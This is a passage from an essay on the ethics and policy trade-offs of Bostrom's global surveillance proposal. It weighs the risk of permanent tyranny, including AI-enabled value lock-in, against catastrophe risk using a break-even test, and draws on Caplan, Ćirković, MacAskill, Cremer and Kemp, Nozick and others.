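Surveillance might also make some catastrophes more likely. Bostrom points out that the bloodiest wars between states have depended on governments that were very good at taxing, conscripting and spreading propaganda. He thinks stronger domestic control could help states verify arms treaties, but finds it equally plausible that it would make war between them more dangerous if they had no reliable way to settle their disputes.

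### Could surveillance create more attackers?

Ćirković proposes that the system could also add to the danger because totalitarianism radicalizes a significant fraction of the apocalyptic residual. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye is a young astrophysicist who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution. The authorities brand her a traitor and send her to a labour brigade, and the army later recruits her to work at a secret radio base. By the time a message arrives from another planet, warning humanity to stay silent, she despises people so much that she replies and invites an invasion.

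Ćirković fears that more surveillance and policing would bring society closer to totalitarianism, which would radicalize more people. The larger number of attackers would then seem to justify still more surveillance.

A novel can show how such a thing might happen, but it isn't evidence of how often it does. Ye turns against humanity because of her father's murder and her own punishment, so the story is more about persecution than surveillance. Her main ally is an American billionaire radicalized by ecological ideas rather than by a totalitarian state. Aum Shinrikyo, the best-documented real group of this kind, formed in a democracy.

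Research on ordinary terrorism gives the idea some support. The economist Alan Krueger found that countries with fewer civil liberties tended to produce more international terrorists. The economist Alberto Abadie found that terrorism was most common in countries with an intermediate level of political freedom and rarer in both very free and very repressive ones. A country that moved from freedom towards tyranny might therefore see more terrorism on the way. But these studies compare countries that differ in many other ways, and very few terrorists want to end civilization.

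How much the effect would matter depends on how the danger varies with the number of attackers. On Bostrom's assumption that a weapon is as likely to need ten attackers as a thousand, a system that doubled the number from 8,000 to 16,000 would raise the risk of catastrophe by only about 8%. If the risk were instead proportional to the number of attackers, it would double from 10% to 20% before the system stopped anyone. Removing four-fifths of that would leave 4%, so the system would lower the original risk by 6 points instead of 8. In the first example, that would cut the margin left for *L* from 3 points to 1. Ćirković thinks that even an easy weapon would probably need a minimum number of attackers and some coordination between them, which is some reason to expect the number to matter.

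Wrongful arrests would make enemies more directly. If the system imprisoned 800,000 innocent people and one in a thousand came to hate humanity enough to attack it, there would be 800 new attackers, a tenth of Bostrom's figure for the whole residual. Questioning people and letting them go would presumably create far fewer.

### How likely is a tyranny that lasts?

Past tyrannies suggest that tyranny is hard to sustain. In *What the Future Holds*, the economist Bryan Caplan says the best thing about the main totalitarian regimes is that they did not last very long. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin's death, and the Communist Party fell from power in 1991. After Mao died, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives.

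Caplan thinks a future totalitarian regime could last longer than earlier ones. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a guide from the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, draws on his reasons. A worldwide regime would have no free neighbours to show its subjects that life could be better. Improved surveillance would help it find dissidents, and new ways of controlling behaviour might prevent dissent. Longer-lived leaders would also delay the succession struggles that have softened or split earlier regimes.

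AI could make succession matter even less. A dictator's heirs may not share his beliefs, but he could train an AI to enforce them after his death, and copies of it could keep doing so indefinitely. This would be one form of value lock-in, in which one group's values become permanent because nobody is left who can change them.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse include value lock-in among the challenges advanced AI will bring. They think AI is likely to produce a century of technological progress in under a decade. That would raise both risks in the break-even test, since they expect new weapons of mass destruction and AI-enabled autocracies.

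MacAskill and Moorhouse also worry that people would have too little time to think if events sped up. If the past century had happened ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier. A government that had to choose between surveillance and catastrophe at that speed might create a tyranny without meaning to. To prevent a permanent concentration of power, MacAskill and Moorhouse want democratic countries to share data centres and chip production, and many parties to keep access to the best AI. These measures would also make it harder for one government to take over a surveillance network, though they might give attackers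 better tools.

Estimates of the risk of tyranny are little more than guesses. In his book chapter on the totalitarian threat, quoted in his Econlib post (2008), Caplan gives a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. Spread evenly, that is about 0.5% per century, so setting *t* at 5% assumes that the system would add about ten times that risk. Caplan made his estimate long before current AI, and he left out tyrannies that last less than a thousand years, which could still be terrible.

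A writer on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, estimates that if a single world government already existed, the chance of totalitarianism within the next century or two would be "far less than 50%". The writer still thinks that even a relatively small risk should give people pause.

*Stable totalitarianism*, an overview of the problem, offers some reassurance because a regime would have to take several unlikely steps. It would need to dominate much of the world, by conquest or by taking over a great power or a world government, and then entrench itself. But a global surveillance system could remove some of those obstacles in advance. If a would-be tyrant faced three obstacles and had a 20% chance of overcoming each, the chance of overcoming all three would be 0.8%. If the system had already removed two, the chance would be 20%.

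Bostrom himself warns that global governance could create a "single point of failure", because a world government that fell to a pernicious ideology or special interest might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Today, people can compare countries and sometimes move between them.

### Could a careful project make tyranny less likely?

Bostrom suggests that a well-meant surveillance project begun in calm times might pre-empt a more dangerous one begun in a panic. If he is right, *t* could even be negative, because the choice would be between two surveillance systems rather than between surveillance and freedom.

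Suppose there is a 20% chance this century of a crisis in which frightened governments rush to build a panopticon, and a 30% chance that such a project leads to lasting tyranny. The world then already faces a 6% chance of tyranny by that route. If a careful project would replace the reckless one and has a 5% chance of leading to lasting tyranny, *t* is −1 percentage point, and building early reduces the risk of both tyranny and catastrophe.

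The result changes easily with the assumptions. If the chance of a crisis is 10%, the reckless project adds only a 3% chance of tyranny, 2 points less than the careful one. Starting early would also not prevent the panic. If a crisis still came 20% of the time, and in 15% of those cases the government used it to remove the safeguards and seize permanent control, the risk from the careful project would rise from 5% to 8%, again 2 points worse than waiting.

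Almost anyone who wants power can also claim to be keeping it from somebody worse. Bostrom mentions that many scientists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, justified their work by the danger that Nazi Germany would get the bomb first. They kept working after Germany's defeat. A surveillance project could also outlive the reason for starting it, so the pre-emption argument is much stronger for a project that has to stop if the expected crisis does not come.

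Bostrom also thinks society might drift into near-total surveillance without any crisis, because collecting information gets easier and people find it convenient. If so, the test should count only the risk of tyranny and the loss of liberty that the system adds beyond what people would face anyway.

### How bad would it be, and what is liberty worth?

Whether *b* is above or below 1 depends mostly on how long the tyranny lasts. Suppose a catastrophe kills 15% of people, who each lose 40 years of life, and halves the quality of life for everyone else for 20 years. That comes to about 14.5 lost years per person. Now suppose a tyranny takes away a tenth of the value of everybody's life. If it lasts a century and the population stays the same size, the loss is equivalent to 10 years for each person alive at any one time, and *b* is about 0.7. If it lasts a thousand years, the loss is 100 years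 and *b* is about 7. With *t* at 5%, the risk of tyranny would then be as bad as a 35-point rise in the risk of catastrophe, and the system would fail even if the chance of catastrophe without it were one in three.

Many people would say that a regime like Stalin's takes away far more than a tenth of what makes life worth living. But if the catastrophe were human extinction, *b* could be well below 1, because people living under a tyranny are still alive and might one day overthrow it.

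Bostrom's threshold weakens the case for the panopticon in this comparison because the threshold falls short of existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Civilization could recover from losing 15% of its people, but by definition it could not recover from a permanent tyranny. The essay *Singleton* predicts that a single world government would reduce most large dangers, including nuclear war and pandemics, but describes a stable tyranny with mass surveillance as itself an existential risk. Anyone who cares a great deal about future generations should therefore give permanent tyranny a very large *b*.

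We can think about *L* by asking what risk people would accept to avoid the cameras. If a catastrophe kills 15% of people, a 3% chance of it gives each person about a 1 in 220 chance of dying that way. That is well below an American's lifetime risk of dying in a road accident, which most Americans accept for the freedom to drive. Someone might understandably prefer that risk to wearing a camera for life. But this comparison counts only a person's own death, and accepting a risk for oneself doesn't mean accepting it for one's grandchildren.

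The test also leaves out the system's cost, about $1.1 trillion a year. At $10 million per life, the standard figure Caplan uses, that is equivalent to 110,000 lives a year, or 11 million over a century. This is nearly 1% of the 1.2 billion deaths in Bostrom's threshold, so the cost alone would use up almost a third of the 3-point margin. The share would be larger if governments could save lives for less than $10 million each, as they often can in poor countries.

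### Who gets to choose the numbers?

Small changes in these guesses decide whether the system passes, so whoever makes the guesses has a great deal of influence. An agency that hoped to run the system could cite secret intelligence and claim that the risk of catastrophe was 10% when an honest estimate was 5%, which would change the answer in the first example.

In their 2021 paper "Democratising Risk", Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argued that the study of existential risk relied too heavily on the moral outlook of an unrepresentative group, used poor methods to assess risk, and paid too little attention to the dangers of extreme countermeasures. They wanted researchers to state their moral and factual assumptions openly, learn from risk assessment in other fields, include a wider range of people, and make the field's judgments more democratic. They gave Bostrom's panopticon as an example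 of a proposal that an authoritarian state could co-opt.

Bostrom's defenders answer that such critics overstate what he recommends. A commenter on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay critical of his paper, thinks he would agree that totalitarianism and surveillance carry enormous risks. Bostrom does acknowledge such risks in the paper, but he published it in a policy journal, with a box of policy implications at the top. There he writes that general protection against weapons anybody could make would require real-time worldwide surveillance, perhaps in place before anyone invents the weapon, and he does not mention tyranny. Even if Bostrom did not intend to recommend such surveillance, a minister who read only the box could easily take it as advice, so Cremer and Kemp have a good point about how people might use the paper.

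Voting alone would not settle the numbers. Suppose 60% of people put *L* at 1 point and the other 40% put it at 10, perhaps because their families have lived under a secret police. With 3 points of margin, a majority would vote for the system, but the system would fail the test because the average loss would be 4.6 points. Letting everyone take part would still be better than leaving the choice to a small group, because it would reveal that many people expect to lose much more than others.

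In a 2023 article subtitled "Safeguarding humanity or globalising power?", Tom Hobson and Olaf Corry make a similar criticism of "existential security", which treats the survival of humanity as a goal of security policy. They worry about who would speak for humanity and what that authority would allow those people to do. A threat to everyone can seem to justify almost any measure, and a government that claims to act for humanity can dismiss its opponents as a danger to everyone.

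Ćirković thinks they partly misunderstand Bostrom. He reads Bostrom's measures as increasing the potential for totalitarianism only in proportion to the size of the threat, and accepts that something like the panopticon might be necessary in a sufficiently unlucky world. This is a fair defence of the principle, but it helps less in practice, because the people who would gain power from the measures might also judge how large the threat was.

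Caplan draws on history to make a political case for caution. He argues that the twentieth century's totalitarian movements treated problems as intolerable that later turned out to be bearable, or better than the cure. Countries that "did nothing" about poverty often grew rich, while countries that waged total war on it often starved. He fears that exaggerated warnings of doom could become the reason for creating a world government that turns totalitarian. This lesson applies much less well to a germ that kills billions in its first month than to problems that leave time to change course, because a government that waited to see whether the danger was real might not get a second chance. Caplan says that he has never lost a night's sleep over the possibility.

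### Views that reject the sum

Some philosophers would object to the test whatever numbers went into it, because it lets a large enough gain in safety justify a loss of liberty. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick argued that rights are constraints on what anyone may do, not goals to promote. On his view, the police may not frame an innocent man even to prevent a riot that would kill several other innocent people. Likewise, if people have a right not to have cameras in their bedrooms, a state may not install them just because the benefits outweigh the harms.

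This objection applies to the cameras more than to interception. Most people who believe in such constraints allow force against an attacker, so they could let an officer stop someone who is about to release a plague. But they would forbid finding him by watching billions of people who threaten nobody.

People can waive their rights, so a state could ask for volunteers to wear the tags, but it would still have to compel anyone who refused. Even if only one person in a million refused, that would be 8,000 people worldwide, and they could include every plotter.

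Nozick hoped largely to avoid the question of whether people may violate constraints to prevent "catastrophic moral horror". Many philosophers think they may when the stakes are high enough, though not for ordinary gains. On this view, preventing a few thousand murders could never justify the panopticon, but preventing a billion deaths might. This view is more plausible than an absolute ban, but it brings back some of the guesswork. A state would still have to decide whether a 1% chance of a billion deaths was enough, and the uncertainty about *c* would matter as much as before.

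Harris thinks freedom and survival can conflict, and he would choose freedom, which he calls "certainly as precious, perhaps more precious than life". He is still weighing one against the other, with a very large value for *L*. Elsewhere in the same paper, he agrees with the astronomer Martin Rees, who asked whether people could protect civilization without sacrificing "too much" privacy, diversity and individualism. Harris adds liberty and autonomy to the list. Worrying about sacrificing too much implies that some smaller sacrifice would be acceptable.

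Harris's preference is admirable in someone who risks his own life for freedom. It is harder to defend as a policy, because a catastrophe would also kill people who would rather have worn the tag, as well as children too young to choose. But a government that built the system would also force people who share his values to live with it.

Persson and Savulescu accept that the two risks can be weighed, but they give liberty less weight. They develop this view with Thomas Douglas in *Autonomy and the Ethics of Biological Behaviour Modification*, which tells a story about "moral technology" set in 2100. Everyone has a phone implanted in the earlobe at birth, and the government hacks the network so that it works like the God Machine. The government uses it only to prevent crimes that would have led to prison, and then abolishes prisons. The paper concludes that even where the technology reduces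 autonomy, people's well-being and the most basic rights of others plausibly outweigh the loss.

They argue that the technology need not always reduce autonomy. Ulysses chose to be restrained when he had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Someone who connected to the technology voluntarily could make the same kind of choice. They admit that criminals would be unlikely to volunteer, so the state would have to compel them, but they point out that prison is also compulsory and prevents crime less well.

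*The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* quotes the philosopher David DeGrazia on the same side. He warns against exaggerating the value of freedom, because moral behaviour is also extremely important "independently of how free it is". The review also quotes Bronstein, who doubts that moral perfection is worth giving up so much autonomy on a large scale. A system that stopped only catastrophes would not aim at moral perfection, so this doubt counts less against it than against the God Machine.

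The appeal to basic rights is strong when the choice is between a murderer's autonomy and his victim's life, but most of the people who lose liberty under the panopticon are not murderers, and they have basic rights too. Savulescu and his co-authors acknowledge possible objections that the technology is too prone to misuse, or that accepting it would lead to unjustified control of people's minds. They set these objections aside because they want to show only that using the technology would not always be wrong. In the break-even test's terms, they compare *L* with the harm prevented and leave out *t*.
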